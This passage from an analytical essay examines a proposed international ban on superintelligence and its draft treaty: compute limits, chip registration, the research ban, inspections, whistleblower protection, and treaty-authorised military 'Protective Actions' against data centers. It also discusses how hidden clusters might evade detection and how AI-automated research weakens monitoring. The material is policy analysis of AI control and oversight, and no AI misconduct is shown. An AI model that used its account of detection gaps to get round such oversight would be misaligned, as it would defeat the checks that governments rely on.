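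Yudkowsky and Soares address this kind of worry on their website, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*. They think leaders who understood the danger would have no reason to build superintelligence, since even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons against its enemies. They concede that a government might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They say a coalition of, for example, the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain should then make its readiness to act in self-defense so clear that nobody miscalculates. (Self-defense is also the legal ground for force in the draft treaty's *Article XII*.) If pressure fails, they write, military force "may be required". They call this "not ideal" but think saving the human race would justify a limited attack, and even a war if the other country escalated.

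If their premise is right, this explains why the risk of war would be worth taking, but it does much less to show that the risk is small. The leaders most likely to ignore the warning are those who think superintelligence is safe, and they would also see the strike as plain aggression and have the most reason to retaliate. A clear warning helps less with a nuclear-armed government that believes the coalition is serious but wrong than with one that doubts the coalition's resolve.

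The precedents on the website are easier cases. One is the American strike on Iran in June 2025. As at Osirak, the target country had no nuclear weapons and no treaty authorized the attack. The other is humanity's eighty-year record of controlling nuclear weapons, which the authors call "a pretty good job". That record includes North Korea, which built its bomb in defiance of international law, and nobody bombed its reactors to prevent this. The world has lived with several such failures, but on the authors' own premise, a single failure would defeat a ban on superintelligence.

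Reason's reviewer listed the GPU limit, the research ban and the attacks on data centers together and called them "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". The reviewer expected a ban that relied on "militarized international bodies" to put the world on a permanent wartime footing. This objection, too, is mainly about substance, and it applies to more than airstrikes, because the plan needs police powers over researchers and chip owners in every country, every day, while a strike on a foreign data center might never happen. "Casual" is a complaint about tone, and it is only half fair. Yudkowsky and Soares write that proposing the research ban "brings us no joy", and they admit on the website that the chip limit would leave people worse off in some ways. But Reason also quotes them as writing that their measures "wouldn't make much of a difference with regard to state power", which is hard to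 reconcile with intelligence agencies hunting for underground research networks.

Mowshowitz, who doesn't endorse the ban, defended it against the charge of authoritarianism. He thinks it would restrict people's practical freedoms less than Britain's Online Safety Act does. A reader objected that he had given no evidence for this.

Transformer's *Book Review* contains the clearest complaint about wording. The reviewer found the measures understandable given what the authors believe, but thought the book described them in "the most shocking way possible" and should instead have noted that all international agreements rest implicitly on threats of military force. In one respect this advice would have made the book less accurate. Governments keep many agreements, such as those on postal services or patents, without anyone expecting military action, and Yudkowsky had admitted in 2023 that threatening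 a country that never signed is extraordinary. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* uses calmer wording, describing a worldwide ban "enforced like nuclear nonproliferation treaties", but few readers would guess from this that the plan includes attacking a nuclear power.

Transformer's reviewer also wanted more explanation of why governments should choose these measures over others. A commenter replied that 233 pages can't cover everything and pointed to the website. Collier argues that the chip controls follow from a very specific set of beliefs, including that the danger will come from a single AI that advances suddenly and that other systems can't monitor or counter. If AI improves more gradually, governments will have more warning and more than one chance to get safety right. An attack on an unfinished data center would then be much harder to justify, because the coalition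 would have time to see what its owner did with it. Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments don't depend on a sudden advance, but Collier was not convinced.

Yudkowsky has not since disowned the language of force. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, from April 2026, he wrote that it would be beneath his dignity to pretend that the treaty was "not an invocation of force", and he described that force as "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". This is a reasonable answer to people who read the book as a call for violence, since anyone who knows the rule can stay safe by obeying it. It answers Reason's criticism less well, because a predictable law can still be too strict. The nuclear power in the book's example had also never accepted the rule, yet could avoid the strike only by obeying it.

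## What the book's draft treaty forbids and how cheating would be found

In the book's example, the coalition acts against a data center that a nuclear power has started to advance AI. A treaty needs more exact rules so that one government can show that another has broken them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, has articles on training, chips, research and inspections, and its Article XII permits force in response to most breaches. The drafters write that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are guesses. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues reused most of the text in their model agreement, which includes a long commentary.

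The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely apply that test to a finished system, so *Article II* requires members to assume that a project aims at superintelligence if it breaks the training limits without permission from the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), the treaty's supervising body. An accuser therefore needs to show only that a training run was too large and had no permission, whereas in the book the coalition would have to judge what a data center's owner intended.

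### Limits on training runs

Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, and smaller runs are unrestricted. The November agreement keeps both numbers, calling 10^24 the Strict Threshold and 10^22 the Monitored Threshold. The ban is very strict by current standards. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times the permitted compute, and even DeepSeek-V3, a much cheaper Chinese model, used about three times the limit. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models above 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies from 10^26, but neither law bans training at those levels.

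Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, compared the situation to driving toward a cliff in fog, where it is sensible to brake early. The limit is therefore slightly below the size of models that seemed safe in August 2025, which leaves some room for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a limit below what already exists.

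A lower cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments can't recall those copies, but Scher and colleagues think governments could still prevent large modifications to them.

For a training run in the monitored range, the developer's government sends the ISIA the training code and gives ISIA staff supervised access to the data. The run may begin if the ISIA doesn't reply within 30 days, but it can extend this deadline repeatedly. The ISIA can also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests can receive exemptions, even above 10^24 FLOP.

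Scher and colleagues tightened this procedure in November. Silence no longer counts as approval, and inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and agree in writing. The code may use only techniques from an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

### Why sixteen chips

A secret training run would defeat these limits, so the treaty also restricts how much computing power anyone may keep without monitoring. Any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s counts as a "covered chip cluster" and must be in a monitored facility.

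Scher and colleagues chose the number partly by calculating what 16 chips could do. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second in FP16, a format that uses 16 bits for each number, and about twice as many, or 1.98 × 10^15, in FP8, which uses eight bits. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip achieves half the FP8 rate, or 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, because chips spend part of a training run waiting for data. At that rate, 16 chips perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second.

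- 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63.1 million seconds, or two years

The owner of 16 unmonitored chips could therefore reach the monitored range in a week, but would need two years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions realistic but optimistic, so a real run might well take longer. The same chips would reach the 10^23 limit on modifying existing models in only 73 days, less time than GPT-4's training took. The rule on modifications would therefore be much easier to break in secret.

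In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares had suggested a limit of eight chips, and Scher was still using eight in his talk in August 2025. According to a footnote to *Article II*, eight was a "clearly-safe limit" and 16 is "likely still safe for some time yet". The main reason for the higher number is that a lower limit makes it harder to find people who keep too many chips. Scher and colleagues say they chose 16 partly because lower limits become increasingly infeasible. A higher limit also affects fewer people.

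They accept that the limit may have to come down to eight chips anyway, and they leave the decision to the treaty's technical staff. A forbidden run would take four years on eight chips instead of two. But if algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues assume, less than eight months of progress would cancel that gain.

### What counts as an AI chip

The book's website put the H100, an AI chip, tens to thousands of times ahead of ordinary processors (CPUs) on AI work, and readers objected to the comparison. One critic pointed out that consumers would first encounter the rule through their graphics cards.

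Someone who had helped write the passage largely agreed, and thought an H100 was probably less than ten times as powerful as a top consumer card. This writer noted that Nvidia also sells desktop AI cards that come within a factor of three of an H100 on most measures, and that the treaty would probably control them. The writer still thought the comparison with ordinary computers was useful, because a ban on the best graphics cards would be tolerable and a ban on laptops would not. The critic replied that most of a laptop's computing power is also in its graphics chip, so figures for CPUs can't show how the rule would affect laptops. The critic is right, and the writer's estimate that an H100 is between 3 and 300 times better than most laptops at AI tasks is too broad to be much help.

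An individual would need 48 desktop cards, each with a third of an H100's capacity, to reach the limit of 16 H100s. Businesses could reach it more easily, because *Article II* treats chips as a cluster if they are "physically co-located", and one of its examples is three servers in the same building. On a literal reading, an animation studio might own a covered cluster without ever using its cards for AI. The drafters leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex that they have not written.

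Another commenter pointed out that the biggest difference between AI chips and gaming cards may be memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and a gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5080 has 16, which limits the size of the models it can train. The treaty counts only operations per second. Scher and colleagues agree that memory matters but think speed matters more. They also admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and that their definition of AI, which they adapted from a US Senate bill, may be too broad, since they don't want it to cover spellcheckers.

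### The research ban

A fixed limit on computation gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP next year. After just over four years it would take 10^22 FLOP, and anyone could train it without telling the authorities.

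To give the same protection, the chip limit would have to fall just as quickly, from 16 H100s to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the 2017 design behind current language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold. Members of the same team have since written that newer data suggest a much faster trend than threefold a year.

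This is the argument for *Article VIII*, which restricts research into better training methods, training across many sites or on consumer hardware, and faster AI chips. It covers chip research partly because more efficient chips use less power, which makes a data center easier to hide. The ISIA would decide which research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. States may not fund, teach, publish or host banned research. These rules also apply when a company in one country employs someone in another to operate chips in a third.

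The September version covers anything that makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use, as well as all research into AI paradigms other than machine learning. In November, Scher and colleagues narrowed the restrictions to research that would materially advance progress toward superintelligence or undermine verification. They explicitly permitted work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. A state that allows banned research could face force, so the change also narrows the grounds for an attack.

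The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

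Each state would have an agency to punish banned research, and foreign inspectors could interview scientists and place auditors in high-risk organizations. A footnote in both drafts suggests that governments might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. The September draft would allow monitoring of the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who used to do restricted work. Scher and colleagues removed the mention of whereabouts in November. The revised rule is less intrusive but would still be a heavy burden on people who had broken no law.

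They think the number of people involved is manageable, since the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. But a few people using a different approach on ordinary computers might escape notice, and Scher called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

### Collecting the chips and controlling new ones

Under Article V, each state has 120 days to find all its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. Owners keep their chips, and large data centers can stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster may have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely. Each state must give the ISIA a register of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update it every 90 days. The state must also announce transfers two weeks ahead. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

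Moving chips into a few known places makes them easier to inspect and to attack. Scher and colleagues write that centralized chips would be easier to "disable" if a member kept violating the agreement; the September notes had used the word "destroy".

Article VI extends the monitoring to new chips. Factories that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips. Members can normally buy AI chips from each other, but exporters must normally refuse to supply non-members. Non-members would also need permission to buy other chips made with 28-nanometer or more advanced technology, including the processors in modern phones and laptops. These limits would put severe economic pressure on a country that refused to join, well before anyone considered force.

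Such controls are plausible because a few companies dominate the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Scher guessed that three factories produce essentially all the main processors for the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's growing domestic industry is an exception. In November they added a possible cap on annual production, so that a member could not stockpile chips and then leave.

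### Which sites governments could find

The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates for clusters of different sizes. The times assume FP8 and 50 percent utilization, as before.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | How hard to find | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
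| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 |

They think intelligence services could probably locate sites of about 10,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart were less optimistic in 2024, when they thought a search for secret data centers might work above 50,000 chips. The largest sites need so much electricity that their power lines are visible in satellite images. Inspectors might still have to visit every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses about as much power and could conceal a data center. For smaller clusters, governments would depend on sales records, interviews with technicians, offers to buy chips from their owners, and sting operations against smugglers.

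Scher and colleagues expect registration of the smallest covered clusters to take until the second year, but Article V gives states only 120 days. A government could therefore break the rule while trying to follow it. Because the treaty allows force against violators, it should set a deadline that a cooperative state can meet.

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips is a more serious problem because it could complete a forbidden run in 12 days, and Scher and colleagues don't know whether anyone would find it. They estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, enough for at least a hundred such clusters. This fits poorly with their expectation that few loose chips will be missing once governments have listed the covered clusters.

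How much this matters depends on how much computation superintelligence requires. The same 1,000 chips would take about 16 years to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's. If dangerous models need at least that much computation, the treaty can still work even if governments miss many small clusters. But if better algorithms make 10^24 FLOP enough, a single missed cluster could defeat it. The chip rules therefore depend heavily on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

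### Checks on use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections

Article VII requires continuous checks of what the chips at declared sites are doing. Inspectors can use cameras, measure power, limit the speed of connections between chips, and rerun declared jobs, all methods that Scher and Thiergart had studied in 2024. If the inspectors still can't tell whether the work is permitted, the operator must switch the chips off. Weaknesses in the verification technology could therefore halt permitted work, and Scher described that technology in August 2025 as still at an early stage of research. In November, Scher and colleagues added the option of installing mechanisms to disable chips remotely.

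Military and intelligence data centers could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues say this would make the agreement easier to accept but might seem unfair to other members. They cite a precedent for permanent inspectors: the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two at every commercial nuclear plant.

Both drafts also rely on people inside secret projects to report violations. Members must protect anyone who reports a violation in good faith from dismissal, prosecution and violence, and must offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Confidentiality agreements can't prevent such reports. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no comparable protection. Scher and colleagues considered rewards for informants, but worried that this might look like paying people to betray their countries. Asylum would do little for a scientist who can't leave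 a guarded military site, but even a secret project employs many people, and a report from any one of them could expose it.

A member with credible information about a suspected site can request a challenge inspection. The host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Nobody could empty a large data center unnoticed in a day, but its operator might have time to erase records of what the chips had done. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year, which may be enough to check sites of 10,000 chips but not a large number of small clusters.

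The September draft lets a majority of the Executive Council order an inspection. The November proposal by Scher and colleagues requires consensus, and since the council's first members are the United States and China, either could block an inspection of its own territory. This weakens inspections between the two main rivals, where they are most needed. The two countries would partly make up for this by running their own verification programs, with full access to the information that the agreement's technical body collects.

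The drafts also allow members to spy on countries outside the treaty, which have no duty to admit inspectors, and encourage members to help each other do so.

### When running a model becomes the danger

Both drafts allow people to keep using existing AI models, which makes the halt much less costly than closing every large cluster. Scher and colleagues justified this by assuming that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much just by being used. They warned that if AI could automate a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

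A year later, the assumption looks out of date. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. Humans also supervised the work, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude could do a quarter of the research alone.

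METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, provides some outside support. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI itself, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the size of the effect. Still, both estimates suggest that existing models can speed up AI research considerably, the situation in which Scher and colleagues said controls on training would not be enough.

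Slow connections between chips would prevent a large training run, but a model could still design new algorithms by producing text and code. Tracking a few thousand researchers would also achieve less if a small group could hand much of its work to copies of a model. Inspectors would need to know what people were asking the models to do, which could mean reading private or commercially valuable work. AI companies already look for users who seek help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues were unsure how complete that monitoring is.

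Article VII already calls for switching off chips that inspectors can't verify. In 2025 this looked like a fallback for difficult cases. With the models of 2026, it could apply to many of the data centers that run the most capable systems, which would bring the treaty much closer to Yudkowsky's original demand to close all the large clusters.

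## What the draft treaty allows against a violator

Two articles of the September 2025 draft cover how members can respond if a government trains a forbidden model or refuses to let inspectors look for one. Article XI sets out how members settle disputes, and Article XII permits "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes. A member that believes it has good evidence can attack without completing the dispute procedure or getting anyone's permission.

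### Disputes between members

A member that suspects another of a breach notifies that government, along with the ISIA's Director-General and Executive Council. The accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The drafters borrowed this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 but halved its ten-day limit because AI can advance quickly. In their notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, they write that even five days may be too long.

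If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Executive Council to examine it and order a challenge inspection. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives five of the Council's 15 seats to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) and the other ten to elected states from different regions. A simple majority decides, so eight votes are enough when everyone attends. No member has a veto, so even China or the United States could lose a vote about a data center on its own territory.

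When the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take Protective Actions. A government that has hidden a data center probably won't surrender its chips when the Council tells it to, so sanctions and Protective Actions matter most in a serious case.

These powers resemble those in the Chemical Weapons Convention less than the drafters suggest. The convention's article *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions* allows the conference of all members to recommend "collective measures", which must conform with international law. The conference must refer the gravest cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The article does not authorize any member to use force.

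The dispute procedure also applies only between members, so a country that never joined has no right to a notice or to five days to answer.

### When a member may attack

Under Article XII, a member may take Protective Actions when there is "credible evidence" that a state or "other actor" is conducting, or imminently intends to conduct, activities aimed at superintelligence that break the rules on training, chips or research. The other actor could be a company or a terrorist group. The draft doesn't define credible evidence or require a member to show it to anyone before attacking. This is a serious gap because a state could attack on mistaken evidence, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that it never found.

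Under Article II, members can assume that an unauthorized training run is aimed at superintelligence, but this assumption does not extend to undeclared chips. An animation studio that failed to register its graphics cards would therefore not be a legitimate target unless there was also evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Refusing an inspection is not a listed ground for force either, although other governments would probably take a refusal as evidence that the site had something to hide.

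Article XII applies to "a Party or a non-Party". The drafters note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after signing and leaving. The world has survived this, but they think it could not survive one outsider's superintelligence, which they call "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". Article I therefore lets only members own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A non-member with a large data center is doing something the treaty forbids, even though it never agreed to it.

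The draft lets a single "State Party" decide to attack. The Executive Council may recommend an attack, but a state doesn't need its recommendation, and the draft gives the Council no power to forbid an attack in advance. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. That is true, but a treaty need not authorize such attacks. Article XII authorizes them in advance for any member whose evidence is credible and whose response is necessary and proportionate, and the attacker is the first to judge whether it meets those conditions.

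Protective Actions should be a last resort. Members must normally try other approaches first, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft doesn't specify how many of these a member must try or for how long. The examples don't include the dispute procedure, although Article I describes it as a way to minimize unnecessary attacks.

Members may also skip all of this in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which the drafters don't define. In the same article, they justify pre-emptive action by the "scale and speed" of the threat from superintelligence in general. A government that wanted to strike could therefore claim that almost any case was time-sensitive.

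### A secret site with 10,000 chips

How often that claim would be justified depends on how fast a violator could move. The drafters don't work through a case, so the example here is a new calculation from their assumptions. Suppose a government hides 10,000 H100s, and a rival notices and complains the moment training begins. Each chip performs 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, so the site performs 9.9 × 10^18.

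- 10^24 ÷ (9.9 × 10^18) ≈ 101,000 seconds, or 28 hours
- 10^26 ÷ (9.9 × 10^18) ≈ 10.1 million seconds, or 117 days

| Time since training began | What happens | Training so far |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Inspectors get in, if the ISIA called for an inspection at once | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 28 hours | The run reaches the treaty's limit | 10^24 FLOP |
| 36 hours | Deadline for acknowledging the complaint | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
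| 5 days | Deadline for an explanation | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6 days | Inspectors get in, if the ISIA waited for the explanation | 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 117 days | The run reaches 100 times the limit | 10^26 FLOP |

The run would pass the limit eight hours before the accused government had to acknowledge the complaint. Inspectors could arrive before the run passed the limit only if the Council approved the inspection immediately, and they would then have four hours left. If the purpose of an attack is to keep a run below the limit, every case of this size is an emergency, and the duty to try other measures first has little effect.

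But the limit is deliberately cautious, so a run that passes it isn't necessarily dangerous yet. By the sixth day, the hidden site would have done about as much training as went into gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues list among the near-frontier models of 2025. If the danger begins closer to 10^26 FLOP, the rival has almost four months to respond, which is enough for an explanation, an inspection and an appeal to the Security Council, but perhaps not for sanctions to change a determined government's mind.

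This margin would shrink. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume they would without a research ban, then after one year the site could match today's 10^26 FLOP run in 39 days, and after two years in 13 days. Epoch AI estimated that the largest site in May 2026 had about 760,000 H100-equivalents, which on the same assumptions could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 37 hours. Nobody could hide a site that large, but its government could expel the inspectors and start training. An exception for emergencies makes much more sense for that case than for a hidden site with 10,000 chips.

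The drafters could therefore have tied the exception to the time left before a plausible danger. They could also have required a quick vote, as Article III already does when the Council can't reach consensus on certain technical changes within 24 hours. A similar vote before a strike would take one of the 117 days for the hidden site, but most of the 37 hours for the largest one.

### What the attacker may do

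The draft gives four examples of Protective Actions: cyber operations to sabotage AI development, interdiction or seizure of chips, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and physical disabling of facilities or assets that directly enable AI development. An attacker need not start with the mildest. The word "directly" would probably cause arguments, for example over whether it covers a power station that supplies both a data center and a town.

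The draft treaty also allows force in response to a breach of the research ban, but these methods are designed for hardware and buildings. A forbidden project run by a few people with laptops would offer very few such targets. The drafters don't explain what a foreign government may do to the researchers themselves.

Article XII does not mention nuclear weapons, although the book specifies a conventional airstrike and accepts the risk of nuclear retaliation. The requirement of proportionality is a weak limit on a nuclear attack against a data center when the harm to be prevented is the death of everyone. The requirement that the attack be necessary is a stronger limit, since conventional weapons can destroy a data center.

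Members must minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The wording is cautious for a strike that may take place in a populated area. Scher and colleagues chose not to require data centers to be built away from cities, because many are already near cities and because they think governments could probably shut the centers down without much collateral damage. Hendrycks and colleagues had recommended remote sites. The draft also doesn't require the attacker to warn the people inside the building. The laws of war would still apply, and they protect civilians more firmly than this clause does.

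The limits on the attacker's aims are stricter. A member may not use a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing broader military goals. The draft also forbids annexation and permanent occupation, but it does not rule out a temporary occupation while troops remove or destroy chips.

The attacker must publish a Protective Action Statement when it begins, or "as soon as security permits". The statement explains the protective purpose, identifies the activities and assets under attack, and commits the attacker to stop once the target meets stated conditions. This is useful because a frightened government could see that the attack was on one data center and not the start of an invasion. But the attacker doesn't have to publish its evidence, and might delay announcing secret sabotage for years.

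### How an attack ends

The attacker must stop when the ISIA certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased, when the chips are verifiably surrendered or destroyed, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. The target therefore has a way to end the attack. (In the version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, another sentence assigns verification to "AIAI", an undefined term that is presumably a mistake for the ISIA.)

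Certification may be very difficult, because inspectors have to enter a country that has just been bombed. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Opinio Juris, 2025) reports that international inspectors lost access after the June 2025 strikes on Iran and could no longer account for about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A government whose main data center had been hit could likewise scatter its remaining chips and shut the inspectors out, so the attack might delay one training run but make the next one harder to find.

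Other members, including the target if it is one, may not treat a "measured" Protective Action as a provocation or respond with reprisals or sanctions. A government would be promising in advance not to retaliate if another country bombed its data center, provided that the attack met the treaty's conditions, though the target would presumably deny that it did.

The Executive Council reviews every attack afterwards. If it finds that one was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can use the same remedies against the attacker as against a violator of the AI rules, including calling for sanctions or recommending Protective Actions. None of these remedies compensates the victim, and the review has no deadline. Still, a review by a majority of 15 states, with no veto, is more scrutiny than a great power normally faces after an airstrike, and it might discourage a government with weak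 evidence from attacking.

### A state that leaves

Under Article XV, a member may withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and 90 days for the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must move its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to ISIA-approved locations or permanently disable them. The United States would have to give up nearly all its AI computing power before leaving.

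Even then, the former member "remains subject to Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. The conditions are meant to make an attack less likely, since neighbors have much less reason to bomb a country without chips or chip factories. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, three years after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those sanctions show that a country doesn't escape pressure by leaving a treaty, but they were not an airstrike, and the Security Council imposed them under its own authority.

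Scher and colleagues also point out that North Korea kept its bombs. They mention stronger barriers to withdrawal that they left out of the draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or new chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working. Either method would be much less violent than a strike, but each government would have to trust its rivals, and the security of the mechanism, with computers its economy depends on.

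### Why the drafters wrote it down

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty could leave all this implicit, as similar agreements often do. They spell it out because they think deterrence is central to the agreement's success. Some governments may wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them, and the drafters want those governments to know what will happen if they try to build it. They also argue that if members would use force anyway, a written rule can limit when and why they do.

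The second reason is better, because an unwritten understanding would lack the limits on conquest, the public statement and the later review. Deterrence, however, depends on everyone interpreting the rule the same way, and the draft doesn't define "credible evidence" or "emergencies". A government that wanted to stay safe could easily learn the training limits, but it couldn't tell how much suspicion would provoke an attack.

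The drafters' first precedent is Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council order military measures to protect international peace. Another is Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. The drafters also cite Israel's bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which the United States joined nine days later, and Operation Desert Fox, a 1998 bombing campaign against Iraq's ability to produce weapons of mass destruction, after Iraq had failed to cooperate with UN inspectors.

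Unlike Chapter VII, Article XII does not provide for a collective decision. The other cases show that states sometimes attack weapons programs and don't need a treaty to do so. The results are less encouraging, since Israel and the United States were bombing the same nuclear program fifteen years after Stuxnet. Repeated attacks may be tolerable when each one delays a program by a few years. But the drafters expect their ban to last for decades, so members might have to detect and stop a determined government again and again.

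### Self-defense before an attack

Article XII takes its legal basis from the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The drafters, who describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law", do not mention that Article 51 preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with two main exceptions, as Koplow explains in *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat* (2016). A state may defend itself, and the Security Council may authorize force if none of its five permanent members vetoes it. Verfassungsblog's *U.S. Attacks on Iran* (2025) takes the strictest view, that self-defense is lawful only when an armed attack occurs and that governments should deal with nuclear dangers through treaties and negotiation.

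Many lawyers accept that a state may strike first if an attack is about to happen. The usual test comes from a dispute over the Caroline, a steamship that British forces attacked in American territory in 1837. The need for self-defense must be immediate and overpowering, with "no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". Some people argue that a state threatened by weapons of mass destruction should be allowed to strike earlier, because it may not survive if it waits too long.

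If the drafters are right about superintelligence, this argument is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons. A country that fails to stop a rival from building a bomb can still deter its use. The drafters believe nobody could deter or defeat a superintelligence, so any strike would have to come before it was finished. Koplow doubts that every breach of a nuclear disarmament treaty would threaten a particular country, but a hostile superintelligence would threaten every country. A government with convincing evidence that a data center was days away from producing one would have a respectable claim to self-defense, even under the Caroline test.

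But Article XII permits an attack much earlier than that. A training run just above 10^24 FLOP breaks the treaty, even though developers have trained many larger models without disaster. Lowering the limit makes a breach weaker evidence of imminent danger. Koplow points out that when a government discovers a violation, it may not know how far the project has gone, how committed the violator is, or whether something short of force would work. All this would probably be unclear if a government found the hidden 10,000 chips. Members can agree to assume that such a site is meant for developing superintelligence, but that doesn't make the threat imminent under general international law.

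State practice is mixed. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. Koplow attributes the criticism to the view that there was still plenty of time for diplomacy. In June 2025, Israel and the United States both wrote to the United Nations to claim self-defense for their strikes on Iran. Opinio Juris reports that critics found the American letter especially weak on whether an Iranian attack was imminent. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found no legal basis for the attacks, but EU officials referred to Israel's right to defend itself.

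So some governments seem willing to excuse a strike on a suspected weapons program, which matters politically even if it doesn't settle the law. Defenders of such strikes also have arguments that would be hard to apply to AI. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026), written after further attacks, discusses the claim that the United States and Iran have been in an armed conflict since 1979, when Iranians seized the American embassy. A state couldn't make that claim if it bombed a data center in a country it had been at peace with.

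### Agreeing in advance to an attack

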